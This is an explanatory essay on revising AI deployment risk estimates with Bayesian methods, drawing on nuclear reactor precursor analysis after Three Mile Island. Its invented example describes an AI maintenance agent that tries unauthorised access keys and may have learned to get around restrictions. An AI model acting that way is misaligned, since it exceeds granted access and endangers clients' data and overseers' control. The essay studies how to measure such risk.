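# Revising estimates of AI deployment risk when warning signs appear

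## How evidence changes a hazard rate

The risk of deploying an AI system depends on how likely serious harm is over a given period of use and how bad that harm would be. Engineers in other fields have quantified both for decades using probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of events that could lead from a fault to an accident and estimates how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the method rose to prominence during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing, and proposes a version for AI developers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that the owners of an AI risk model should revise it as evaluations, incidents and red-team results (findings from deliberate attacks meant to expose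 a system's flaws) come in.

A developer who deploys an AI system has some estimate of how often it will cause serious harm, even if nobody has written it down. That estimate should rise after a warning sign, such as a near miss or a test in which the model does something dangerous. The right increase might be 10% or tenfold, depending on the case. Probability theory determines the size of the increase once someone has specified a few quantities, and most of the disagreement is about those quantities.

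### An invented deployment

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains other firms' software. The agent reads code, runs commands and changes live systems at each client's site. The company fears an accident in which the agent destroys or leaks a client's live data.

The company measures its *exposure*, the amount of operation over which an accident could have happened, in site-years: one client's site in operation for one year. The *hazard rate* is the expected number of accidents per unit of exposure. The company puts it at 0.01 per site-year, or one accident in every hundred site-years. At rates this low the hazard rate and the probability of an accident in one site-year are practically the same number, here 1%. (Risk analysts, Touzet and colleagues among them, also use the bare word *hazard* for a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability. That is a different thing from a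 hazard rate, which is always a number per unit of exposure.)

The agent occasionally tries to use an access key it isn't authorised to use, and the access controls stop it. No harm follows, but an agent that does this is plausibly closer to wrecking a database than one that doesn't. The blocked attempt is a *precursor*, an observed event or condition that is not the accident but makes it more likely or forms part of a path to it. An *early warning* is a measurement that somebody reads as a sign that the hazard rate is rising or about to rise. For this company, it might be a pre-release test in which the new version gets around its access controls more often than the old version did.

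The company's estimate before the evidence arrives is its *prior*, and the estimate it should hold afterwards is its *posterior*. The posterior divided by the prior is the *multiplier*, which seismologists call probability gain.

### Why a common alarm cannot justify a large multiplier

The rule that connects prior to posterior is Bayes' theorem, and it follows from the definition of conditional probability in a line or two. Smith and Koonce (2015) set it out in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a training course for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The probability that a site-year contains both a precursor and an accident can be worked out in either order:

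P(accident) × P(precursor | accident) = P(precursor) × P(accident | precursor)

The upright bar means "given". Dividing both sides by P(accident) × P(precursor) leaves the multiplier on one side:

P(accident | precursor) / P(accident) = P(precursor | accident) / P(precursor)

The numerator of the right-hand fraction is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the multiplier cannot exceed 1 / P(precursor). An alarm that goes off in half of all site-years can at most double the estimate. One that goes off in a tenth of site-years can at most multiply it by ten, and it reaches ten only if the alarm precedes every accident.

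Say the company's blocked attempts occur in 10% of site-years and precede 60% of accidents. In a thousand site-years the counts come out like this:

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| No blocked attempt | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the hundred site-years with a blocked attempt, six have an accident. A blocked attempt therefore raises the estimated risk at a site from 1% to 6%, a multiplier of 6. If a site has no attempt all year, its estimated risk is 4 in 900, or 0.44%.

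The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the dangerous hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the dangerous hypothesis is "this site-year will have an accident". The attempt shows up in 60% of site-years with an accident and in 94 of the 990 without one, about 9.5%, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, where odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become about 6.3 to 99, which is the same 6% probability.

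The likelihood ratio and the multiplier are nearly equal when the prior is small, so people often swap one for the other without harm, but they can differ substantially when the prior is large. In an example from Smith and Koonce, a hospital buys 60% of its radiation sources from manufacturer A and the rest from manufacturer B. Cracks are found in 10% of A's sources and 5% of B's. If a source is cracked, the likelihood ratio in favor of A is 2, yet the probability that A made it rises only from 60% to 75%, a multiplier of 1.25. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, no evidence can double the estimate for a danger already thought more likely than not.

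The ceiling is hard to use in practice because it depends on P(precursor). The company can estimate this for blocked access attempts by counting them, but a test that nobody has run before has no past results to count. P(precursor) is then the probability the developer gave the bad result before seeing it. A developer who expected the new version to fail with probability 70% can raise the risk estimate by a factor of at most about 1.4 after a failure, while a colleague who expected failure with probability 5% could raise it by a factor of up to 20. Both can be reasoning correctly, because the different updates reflect a disagreement they had before the test.

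The denominator should be the probability of any event as alarming as the one observed, because even a common kind of event becomes rare if it is described narrowly enough. An agent might try to use a payroll administrator's key at a hospital on a Sunday night only once in ten thousand site-years, which would seem to allow an enormous multiplier. But the company would have been just as alarmed by a different key on a different night at a bank, and the probability of some event that alarming could easily be one in ten. A narrower description is justified only if its details would be much more probable ahead of an accident than otherwise. The payroll administrator's key might be such a detail, but the day of the week probably isn't.

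### What silence is worth

The 6% and the 0.44% are tied together. A tenth of site-years have the precursor and nine tenths do not, and

0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 0.44% = 1%

Every accident falls either in a site-year with a blocked attempt or in one without, so the overall risk must equal the average of the two groups' risks, weighted by group size. Smith and Koonce teach this as the law of total probability. Before looking, a developer therefore cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower its estimate on average. If the presence of a signal would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. People would argue about how to apply this rule after the AI agent intrusions of 2026.

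A company that estimates a risk at 1% is making a mistake if it would raise the estimate to 6% after a blocked attempt but leave it at 1% after a quiet year. If both reactions were right, then with a 10% chance of a blocked attempt, the average of its future estimates would be 1.5%, and it should already believe 1.5% today. Safety teams are probably more prone to this error than to the opposite one, because nobody wants to be responsible for lowering the estimate. A developer makes the opposite error when it says a clean test result will count as reassurance and then, after a bad result, says the test was never very informative.

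The estimate can rise and fall by different amounts. In the example, it falls by a little more than half in nine site-years out of ten and rises sixfold in the other one. A well-run forecast of a rare accident will show this pattern of many small declines and an occasional large rise. The forecaster was not necessarily complacent if the estimate kept falling before a large rise, or panicked if no accident followed it (as happens after 94 rises in 100).

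How much a year without warning signs lowers the risk estimate depends mostly on the share of accidents that happen without warning. Here that share is four in ten, so a year without signs can cut the estimate to roughly four tenths of its earlier value, but no lower. The absence of signs is evidence only where the company monitors for them. If its logs cover half of its sites, the lack of a recorded attempt at one of the other sites is not evidence of lower risk.

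### One accident, two companies

So far we have assumed a fixed hazard rate of 0.01 and asked only which site-years were dangerous. But the company doesn't know the true rate. It may be 0.002 or 0.05, and each year of operation provides evidence about it.

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If accidents happen at a constant rate r over exposure T, the probability of exactly n accidents is (rT)ⁿ e^(−rT) / n!. According to Smith and Koonce, the model assumes that the rate stays constant, that events do not coincide, and that what happens in one period is independent of what happens in another.

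To describe uncertainty about r itself, risk analysts commonly use a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two settings, a and b. Its mean is a / b. The attraction is that the settings have a plain reading: the prior is worth about as much as having already seen a accidents in b units of exposure. After n more accidents in T more units, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. The revised mean hazard rate is

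(a + n) / (b + T)

Suppose two companies both estimate 0.01 accidents per site-year. The first has little evidence and sets a = 0.5 and b = 50. The second has a long record with similar agents and sets a = 10 and b = 1000. Each then operates for one more site-year and has one accident.

- The first company's estimate goes to 1.5 / 51, or 0.0294. The multiplier is about 2.9.
- The second company's goes to 11 / 1001, or 0.0110. The multiplier is about 1.1.

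Both companies had the same prior mean and saw the same accident, so their revised estimates differ only because the second company's prior was firmer. A single accident can multiply the estimate by at most 1 + 1/a, which is 3 for the first company and 1.1 for the second, no matter how short the exposure.

With a = 0.5 and b = 50, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.00004 to 0.038, a nearly thousandfold range. With a = 10 and b = 1000, it runs from 0.0054 to 0.0157. If someone's 90% range spans a factor of ten, their a is about 2.5, and one accident should raise their mean by a factor of at most 1.4. This is less than most people would guess, I suspect because an accident feels like a refutation of the old estimate.

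The nuclear course has a similar example. Smith and Koonce start from US industry records on how often a reactor loses its outside power supply, which they summarize as a prior with a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 reactor-years, a mean of 0.036 losses a year. One plant then has one such loss in 9.2 years. That plant's record alone would give a rate of 0.109 a year, three times the industry mean. The revised estimate is 0.049, a multiplier of about 1.35. It is a weighted average of the prior mean and the plant's raw rate, and the prior gets 83% of the weight because it counts as 43.96 reactor-years of data, compared with the plant's 9.2.

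This method works only if the denominator, T, counts all site-years of exposure, including those without an accident. If the first company had twenty sites running that year and only one had the accident, T is 20 rather than 1, and the multiplier drops from 2.9 to 2.1.

A prior should also be only as firm as the evidence about the system now in use allows. Suppose the second company built up its thousand site-years with an older model and has just switched to a new one. If it judges that each old site-year is worth only a twentieth of a site-year with the new model, it should shrink both settings by that factor. Ten accidents in 1,000 site-years becomes 0.5 in 50, which puts the second company in the same position as the first. Its estimate is still 0.01, but the next accident will nearly triple it. Wisakanto and colleagues give reasons to expect this situation often with AI. Developers keep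 changing these systems' decision procedures through fine-tuning and new releases, and the systems can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so a calculation that assumes a constant failure rate is not enough. They recommend estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Coarse bands seem right given how little anyone knows, but they can hide the effect of a warning, because a move from 1% to 6% can fall entirely inside one band.

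### When nothing has happened yet

Many AI deployments have no serious accident on record. Operation without an accident is called *event-free exposure*. It is evidence for a lower hazard rate, though it tends to feel like stronger evidence than it is.

Medical statisticians use the rule of three: after n independent trials without the event, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% confidence bound on the event's probability. If the probability per trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the rule for n above 30 and advise doctors to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. For a rate, the bound is 3/T, where T is the event-free observation time. A company with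 300 event-free site-years can therefore put its hazard rate below 0.01 per site-year with 95% confidence.

That bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans readable. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, and the raw rate is zero. Neither figure is much use to a doctor choosing between the agents. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the mean is 0.022% and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. They also varied the strength of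 the prior over a very wide range, and this 95% limit never went above 0.4%.

A new version of an AI agent is much like the new contrast agent, and the previous version's record is the natural starting point for estimating its hazard rate. The starting point matters a great deal when no events have occurred. After 300 event-free site-years, the loosely informed company from before (a = 0.5, b = 50) would estimate 0.0014, while the firmly informed one (a = 10, b = 1000) would estimate 0.0077. The rule of three gives 0.01 for both. Priors meant to express no information do not avoid this problem. Winkler and colleagues show that several standard ones give very different answers when there have been no events, so none of them can be considered neutral.

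Using the upper bound is not always cautious, because overstating a test's false-alarm rate makes a positive result look less serious than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on how often the test raised a false alarm. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that upper bound gives a probability of illness just under 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead set a prior from what they knew about the test and from talks with medical experts. With that prior, the best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1 in 14,000, and the probability of illness is 5.3%.

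Suppose a monitor raises its first alert after 13,000 AI agent runs. An engineer who assumes that the monitor has a high false-alarm rate will treat the alert as weaker evidence of a real problem, and so will unintentionally arrive at a lower estimate of the agent's risk.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts combine several rule-of-three bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level. Suppose an accident needs two independent failures, and neither has occurred in 100 trials. Each bound is 3%, and their product is 0.09%. If every value of each probability was equally likely to begin with, the chance that the true product exceeds 0.09% is under 1%, so the combined figure is much more pessimistic than a 95% bound. Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to be candid instead of conservative, by using the best available information, keeping the whole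 distribution, and leaving caution to the final decision.

### When the system may be in one of two states

A gamma prior has a single smooth hump, and with such a prior one event usually changes the estimate modestly. Some worries about AI call for a prior with two separate humps. The company may think its new agent is most likely fine, with a small chance that training has left it with a settled habit of getting around restrictions. These are two *regimes*, underlying states of the system that each have their own hazard rate, and the company thinks a rate between the two is unlikely.

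Give the bad regime a probability of 5% and a hazard rate of 0.1 per site-year, and the good regime a rate of 0.002. The mean hazard rate is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0069

Most of that figure, 0.005 of it, comes from a state that the company thinks is probably not the actual one. Now a precursor arrives that is ten times likelier in the bad regime. The prior odds of the bad regime were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of 10 makes them 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. The new mean is

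0.345 × 0.1 + 0.655 × 0.002 = 0.036

That is a multiplier of 5.2 from an event that harmed nobody. An actual accident in the first site-year would raise the mean about tenfold, compared with at most threefold under the loose gamma prior.

The mean hazard rate cannexceed 0.1, the rate in the bad regime, so no number of warnings can justify a multiplier above 14.5. A second independent precursor of the same strength raises the mean to 0.084, a third raises it to 0.098, and further warnings add almost nothing. If the mean is close to 0.1 and the agent's behavior still surprises the developer, the developer should probably consider whether the model is missing a third, worse regime.

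The reasoning in the previous paragraph depends heavily on the warning signs being independent. If the agent tries a forbidden key on Monday and again on Tuesday for the same reason, the second attempt was predictable from the first under either regime, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Copies of one model share their flaws, so twenty alarms from twenty sites may provide little more evidence than one.

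The absence of accidents is also evidence. Ten site-years without an accident lower the probability of the bad regime, in which accidents occur at a rate of 0.1 per site-year, from 5% to about 1.9%. Three hundred would almost rule it out, because the company would expect thirty accidents over that period at that rate. This conclusion would apply only to the version of the agent in use during those site-years.

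The two-regime model is also the natural place to use a test result. Touzet and colleagues object that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring what a model can do, although capability scores are only inputs to a risk model. An alarming score can change the odds between regimes, but it does not convert directly into a hazard rate. To work out how much the odds change, someone has to estimate how probable that score would be from a dangerous model and from a harmless one. The hazard rate within each regime has to be estimated from other information, such as who uses the agent, what it has access to, and what could prevent a bad action from causing lasting damage. Without those rates, a test can show that a model has become more capable, but nobody can use it to calculate a multiplier for the hazard rate.

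A precursor such as a blocked attempt may be a step on the way to the accident, or it may only be a symptom of a bad regime. If it is a step, the accident rate is the rate of precursors multiplied by the *escalation probability*, the chance that a given precursor goes on to become the accident, and the danger passes when the company revokes the key. If it is only a symptom, the danger lasts until somebody fixes the model.

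### A baseline that was already moving

All of the calculations above compare the evidence with a normal level, which seldom stays constant for a fast-growing AI product. A *non-stationary baseline* is a normal level that changes over time, which makes an old average the wrong comparison.

Suppose the company's monthly count of blocked attempts has risen fairly steadily from near zero over the past year, averaging two a month, and this month it logs five. If the expected count is two, the Poisson formula gives a 5% chance of five or more, so this month would look like a warning. But a line fitted to the past year's counts would have predicted four this month. With four expected, the chance of five or more is 37%, so a count of five is not unusual.

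Naming a specific alternative makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the agent may have changed, and the true rate may now be six events a month. A count of exactly five is about 4.5 times more probable at that rate than at a baseline of two a month, which is fair evidence of a change. With a baseline of four a month, the ratio is only 1.03, so the same five events barely support a change.

The fifth event can still be a sign of danger even though it fits the trend. If attempts are becoming more frequent at each site, the danger has been growing all year, and the company's estimate should have been growing with it. If the forecast already includes that rise, the company should not count it again as a surprise. A company that had been using the stale average has mainly learned this month that its old estimate was out of date.

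The cause of a rising count matters as much as the rise itself. The simplest cause is more exposure. Twice as many sites with the same agent will produce twice as many blocked attempts. Dividing by site-years shows that the rate is unchanged, but the expected number of accidents across all clients has still doubled. A second possibility is that the rate per site-year is rising because clients give the agent longer jobs or wider access. In that case the hazard has risen, and the estimate per site-year should rise too.

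The last possibility is a *detection change*, a shift in how hard people look or how much they report that changes the count but not the hazard. If the agent makes eight forbidden attempts a month and the logs record a quarter of them, the company sees two. If better logging records half, the company sees four, even though the agent hasn't changed. The company now knows that its old count was too low, which may well be a reason to revise its estimate of the hazard's level, but not evidence that the hazard has increased.

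One month's count is not enough to distinguish these causes. The company would also need the number of sites and the amount of work per site, for the earlier months as well as the alarming one, and the date the logging changed.

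## Reactor near misses after Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on a version of the invented company's problem since 1979. Reactors almost never suffer severe core damage, in which the fuel overheats and breaks down, but smaller failures are common and federal rules require owners to report them. The NRC also knows how long each reactor has run, so it can calculate how often these failures occur.

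In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called the Rasmussen study after its director, Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk from US reactors by combining failure rates for their components. A committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed it in 1978 and recommended that the NRC apply the same analysis to precursors at working plants. In March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and the core overheated. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, and the accident shaped what the programme looked for, because people wanted to know how likely another Three Mile Island was and how close other plants had already come.

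Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, put the frequency of severe core damage at US reactors from 1969 to 1979 between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or between one in 590 and one in 220. Their chart places the Rasmussen estimate near 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, so the new figures were 34 to 90 times higher. Part of that gap exists because the Rasmussen figure is for a core melt, and a core can be severely damaged without melting. Duke Power, a utility, argued that the two measures differ by about a factor of ten, according to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo in which the head of the NRC's research office collected reactions to the report.

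Minarick and Kukielka built a new estimate from operating experience rather than updating the Rasmussen figure. Under the gamma prior described earlier, one accident could raise that figure 34-fold only if the evidence behind it was equivalent to about 0.03 accidents.

### From an event report to a probability

The analysts began with about 19,400 event reports and kept those that described problems such as two or more failures at once, a safety system that did not work when needed, or a complete loss of outside power. They reviewed 529 in detail, classed 169 as precursors and judged 52 of those significant. As a check, they reread a tenth of the reports and found four precursors they had missed. From this they estimated that the first pass had caught 83% of the precursors, according to the minutes of a meeting of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983).

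Analysts then placed each precursor on an *event tree*. The tree starts from an initiating event, such as a leak, and splits into success and failure branches at each safety function that should respond to it. Some paths end in core damage. A *fault tree* supplies the branch probabilities by tracing which component failures would disable a given function. The first analyses used four standard initiating events for most precursors (loss of feedwater, loss of outside power, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line) and estimated many branch probabilities directly from the event reports.

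On 2 February 1973, staff at the Maine Yankee plant tested some valves after an ice storm. Ice kept one from opening and another from opening fully. These valves let water into the pumps that would refill the reactor at high pressure during a leak. There was no leak that day, but the analysts assessed the event using the event tree for a small leak, because the frozen valves would have mattered in that kind of accident.

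The analysts then marked whatever had failed as failed on the tree, but reduced the weight of a failure if the crew could have repaired it in time. The weight was 0.1 if someone could easily have fixed it from the control room, 0.5 if someone would have had to go to the component, and 1 if no quick repair was possible. Everything else on the tree kept its ordinary failure probability, including equipment that had worked that day. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC conference paper, describes the same rule.

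With these values in place, the tree gives the probability of core damage. If an initiating event occurred, the result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that such an event ends in core damage. If equipment was out of order but no initiating event occurred, the result is the increase in core damage probability during that time.

Suppose small leaks occur 0.01 times per reactor-year (an invented figure). The Maine Yankee record lists a duration of 360 hours, so the chance of a leak in that time is 0.01 × 360 / 8,760, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴. If there was an even chance of clearing the ice in time, the event's score is 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the storm had struck that same day, and if the valves were frozen for only 24 hours, the score is 15 times lower. Choices like this one gave reviewers much to dispute.

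The last step is to add up the scores and divide by the operating time:

core damage frequency ≈ (sum of the event probabilities) / (reactor-years)

The reactors in the study had run for 432 reactor-years. The study gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because the core was actually damaged. It gave 0.39 to a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and 0.25 to a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. These three scores add up to 1.64, and dividing by 432 gives 3.8 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which is more than four fifths of the study's upper figure.

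The programme still runs, with fixed thresholds. According to the page for NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is generally a precursor at a probability of 10⁻⁶, an important precursor at 10⁻⁴ and a significant one at 10⁻³, the level at which the NRC reports it to Congress. One significant precursor dates from February 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant had cracked, leaking nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. It also had an emergency sump that debris might have clogged and injection pumps that might have failed during an accident. Analysts assessed these faults together, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) gives their combined probability as 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170.

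### The industry's factor of thirty

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, replied in September 1982 that the core damage estimate was about thirty times too high. Its reviewers said that Minarick and Kukielka had left out backup equipment, given operators too little credit for improvising, and counted some failures that were not relevant. Minogue's memo sets the two groups' scores for the worst events side by side:

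| Event | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

The two estimates of how close the Rancho Seco failure came to core damage differ by a factor of about 700, though nobody disputed that the failure had happened. They differ almost entirely in the probability they assign to escalation. Event reports contain little evidence about that probability because they describe what happened, not what could have happened next.

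INPO's score of 0.27 for Three Mile Island differs for another reason. INPO spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation in several countries instead of 432 in the United States. Including more operating experience is useful, but INPO did not search the additional thousand or so reactor-years for precursors, so any precursors in those years are missing from the numerator.

Minogue worked out that INPO had reached its factor of thirty by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the remaining scores. When he ran both sets of scores through the same full calculation, he got 4.5 × 10⁻³ from the original scores and 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ from INPO's, a factor of six. INPO's result was still fifteen times the Rasmussen figure, although some of that difference again comes from comparing core damage with core melt. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the study for the NRC,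 later lowered its range slightly, to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. The advisory committee doubted that more analysis would close the gap, because subjective judgment played a large part and two groups using identical event trees could still disagree widely.

### Counting one accident three times

Some of the NRC's own staff had a more basic objection, which was that the method counted the same risk more than once.

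Imagine a fleet in which feedwater fails 0.1 times per reactor-year and a single backup pump is out of order 1% of the time. Core damage follows if both happen at once, so its true frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 per reactor-year. Over 1,000 reactor-years an analyst should expect one accident, and could arrive at that number in three ways:

- Count the accidents. There should be about one.
- Count the feedwater failures, of which there should be 100, and give each a score of 0.01 for the chance that the pump was down. The scores add up to 1.
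- Add up the time the pump was out of order, which should be 10 reactor-years, and multiply by the 0.1 feedwater failures expected in each. The result is again 1.

Each method gives the right frequency on its own. An analyst who lists every accident, feedwater failure and broken pump together and adds up their scores will get 3, an estimate three times too high.

The actual overcount is harder to determine. Minarick told the advisory committee's subcommittee that the 1982 figure might be three times too high, he said because the event trees treated failures as independent of one another. Staff in the NRC's reactor regulation office thought the error could be larger. They proposed splitting each accident sequence into a part that analysts observe, such as the loss of feedwater, and a part that they calculate, such as the failure of the pump. An event would then count only if it belonged to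 the observed part. The staff also objected to giving Three Mile Island a score of 1, arguing that it should have received a calculated probability like every other event. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) agree in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. The valve that stuck open could have closed, so the same initial events would not always have led to the same outcome.

The staff's proposal works, but only if the analyst decides how to split the sequences before looking at the record. An analyst who decides afterwards can raise or lower the total by choosing to observe whichever part happened more or less often than expected.

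Adding a precursor estimate to the frequency from a plant's risk model would count the same risk twice, because the model already includes precursors such as losses of feedwater and broken pumps. If both methods give 10⁻⁴, the estimates agree, and the risk is still 10⁻⁴. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the escalation probabilities in the precursor estimate come from a risk model. The operating record mainly adds information about how often precursors happen.

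### Shared causes, repairs and unlike plants

In February 1983 the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey needed to shut down automatically, but both breakers that should have shut it down failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Three days after that, both breakers failed again, and an operator again had to shut the reactor down by hand. If each breaker failed independently once in a thousand demands (another invented figure), both would fail together once in a million, and two double failures in a row would be almost impossible. In fact, the same kind of latch had jammed in both breakers on both occasions.

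Within one event, a shared cause like this makes the probability of a joint failure much higher than the product of the individual probabilities, so a model that omits shared causes will score the event too low. When a shared cause links separate events, the second failure adds little evidence beyond the first, as with the agent that tried a forbidden key on two consecutive days. An analyst who ignores the link can still estimate the average rate of precursors correctly, but will be much too confident in the estimate. The AI agent intrusions of 2026 came in clusters, so they may also have shared causes.

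Several critics pointed out that plants repair what goes wrong. Novak, in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, told a licensing appeal board in 1982 that modifications the NRC had required after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and similar events should remove about 85% of the risk in the new estimate. Minogue replied to INPO that the study had estimated the risk of the 1970s and was never a forecast. That is a fair defence of the study, but a regulator who wants a forecast still has to decide how much to lower the estimate to account for repairs. Minogue left out the three worst events, assuming that the repairs had worked. The remaining precursors gave a frequency in the high 10⁻⁴ range, which he considered compatible with the average of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the plant risk assessments published by then.

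Leaving out events whose faults were later repaired is risky, because repairs do not always reach every plant in time. Crystal River in Florida lost power to its instruments in February 1980, less than two years after a similar failure at Rancho Seco. In 1985 Davis-Besse lost its feedwater and had a relief valve fail to close properly, the same two faults that had started the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC gives that event a probability of 10⁻². Removing every repaired fault also introduces bias, because the remaining events will always look mild, while the next serious accident may well begin with a fault that nobody has noticed yet. A reasonable compromise is to keep the event in the count but reduce the repaired fault's score by however much the repair has been shown to work at other plants.

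The last objection was that an average over unlike plants may describe none of them. A few bad plants can account for most of the total, and a generic event tree can misrepresent an unusual design. The owner of the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed, and one event's score fell from 1.8 × 10⁻² to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling because most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dangers, so rough estimates are good enough for judging a whole fleet. The NRC has instead moved toward plant-specific models, and had 75 of them by 1994. Sattison points out that the more closely a model fits one plant, the less operating experience there is to test it against.

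### What a barrier that held is evidence for

A near miss shows that something went wrong and that something else stopped it. Lewis (1984) combined both facts by writing the probability of a core melt as the probability of a precursor times the probability that the rest of the system then fails. He took his prior from the Rasmussen study and updated it on the number of precursors seen and the absence of a melt. This lowered his estimate of the risk by a factor of 2 to 4. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* (1990) generalizes the idea by treating severe accidents as lesser incidents that escalated, and uses operating experience to revise both the rate of incidents and the chance of escalation.

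A small example shows when near misses should raise an estimate and when they should lower it. Suppose the prior for the precursor rate is equivalent to having seen two precursors in 20 reactor-years, so its mean is 0.1 per reactor-year. The prior for the escalation probability is a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 99) is roughly equivalent to having seen one precursor in 100 escalate, so its mean is 1%. The estimated accident rate is then 0.1 × 1%, or 0.001 per reactor-year.

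Now ten precursors occur and none escalates. The escalation prior becomes Beta(1, 109), and its mean falls to 1/110, or 0.91%. What happens to the accident rate depends on how long the ten precursors took to arrive:

| Observation | Precursor rate | Escalation probability | Accident rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precursors in 20 reactor-years | 0.30 | 0.91% | 0.0027 | 2.7 |
| Ten precursors in 100 reactor-years | 0.10 | 0.91% | 0.00091 | 0.91 |
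| No precursors in 100 reactor-years | 0.017 | 1% | 0.00017 | 0.17 |

In the first row, precursors came five times as fast as expected, and the fact that the barriers held all ten times barely offset that. In the second row, precursors came at exactly the expected rate, so the only new evidence was that the barriers had held, and the estimate fell by 9%. A period with no precursors was far more reassuring than one with ten that stopped short of an accident.

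Over a fixed period, one more precursor that stops short can lower the risk estimate only if the precursor rate is based on more evidence than the escalation probability. Here the prior for the rate is worth two precursors and the prior for escalation a hundred, so the first extra near miss multiplies the rate by 1.5 and the escalation probability by only 0.99. With a looser escalation prior such as Beta(0.1, 9.9), which also has a mean of 1% but is worth only ten precursors, ten that stopped short would halve the mean escalation probability.

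A fall as large as the one Lewis found is also possible with Beta(1, 99) if there are enough precursors. Suppose that none of the 169 precursors from the 1970s had escalated, and that everyone had expected about that many. The escalation probability would drop from 1% to 1/269, a factor of 2.7. But that result depends heavily on how Three Mile Island is classified. Lewis counted no core melts, whereas Wheatley and colleagues include Three Mile Island among the world's core damage accidents, for which they cite a common definition of 1% of the core melting. If it counts as an escalation, the probability drops only to 2/269, or 0.74%.

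The beta calculation also treats all precursors as equally dangerous, so each one that stops short of an accident counts equally as evidence of safety. Real precursors vary in severity. When the 2011 tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the plant where three reactors melted down, one of its four outside power lines survived, and operators used it to keep the reactors under control. A model with a single escalation probability would count this as a success for the plant's defences, whereas an engineer would more likely conclude that the plant had been one power line away from disaster.

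The NRC's method avoids this mistake by scoring each event separately and assuming that equipment that worked had its usual chance of failing. But the resulting scores are very hard to test. The NRC lists eleven significant precursors from June 1981 to February 2002, whose estimated probabilities of core damage sum to 0.042. None led to core damage. If the scores are right, the chance of that outcome was about 96%. If every score was ten times too low, the chance was still about 65%. Eleven serious near misses without an accident therefore favor the NRC's scores over scores ten times higher by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

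### The record since 1980

The first follow-up study covered 1980 and 1981. Sattison gives an average frequency of severe core damage of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year for the 1970s and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for those two years, about fourteen times lower. According to Minogue, a draft of the study found roughly as many precursors (near misses) per reactor-year as before, but with lower probabilities of core damage. The improvement was in the plants' ability to cope with problems, so a count of near misses alone would not have shown it.

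The count did fall later, from 32 precursors in 1988 to 5 in 1997. Sattison warns against reading this as a fall in risk, because the NRC changed its screening rules and models several times during that period. A fair comparison would require running the old events through the new models. The invented company had to watch for the same kind of change in detection in its logs.

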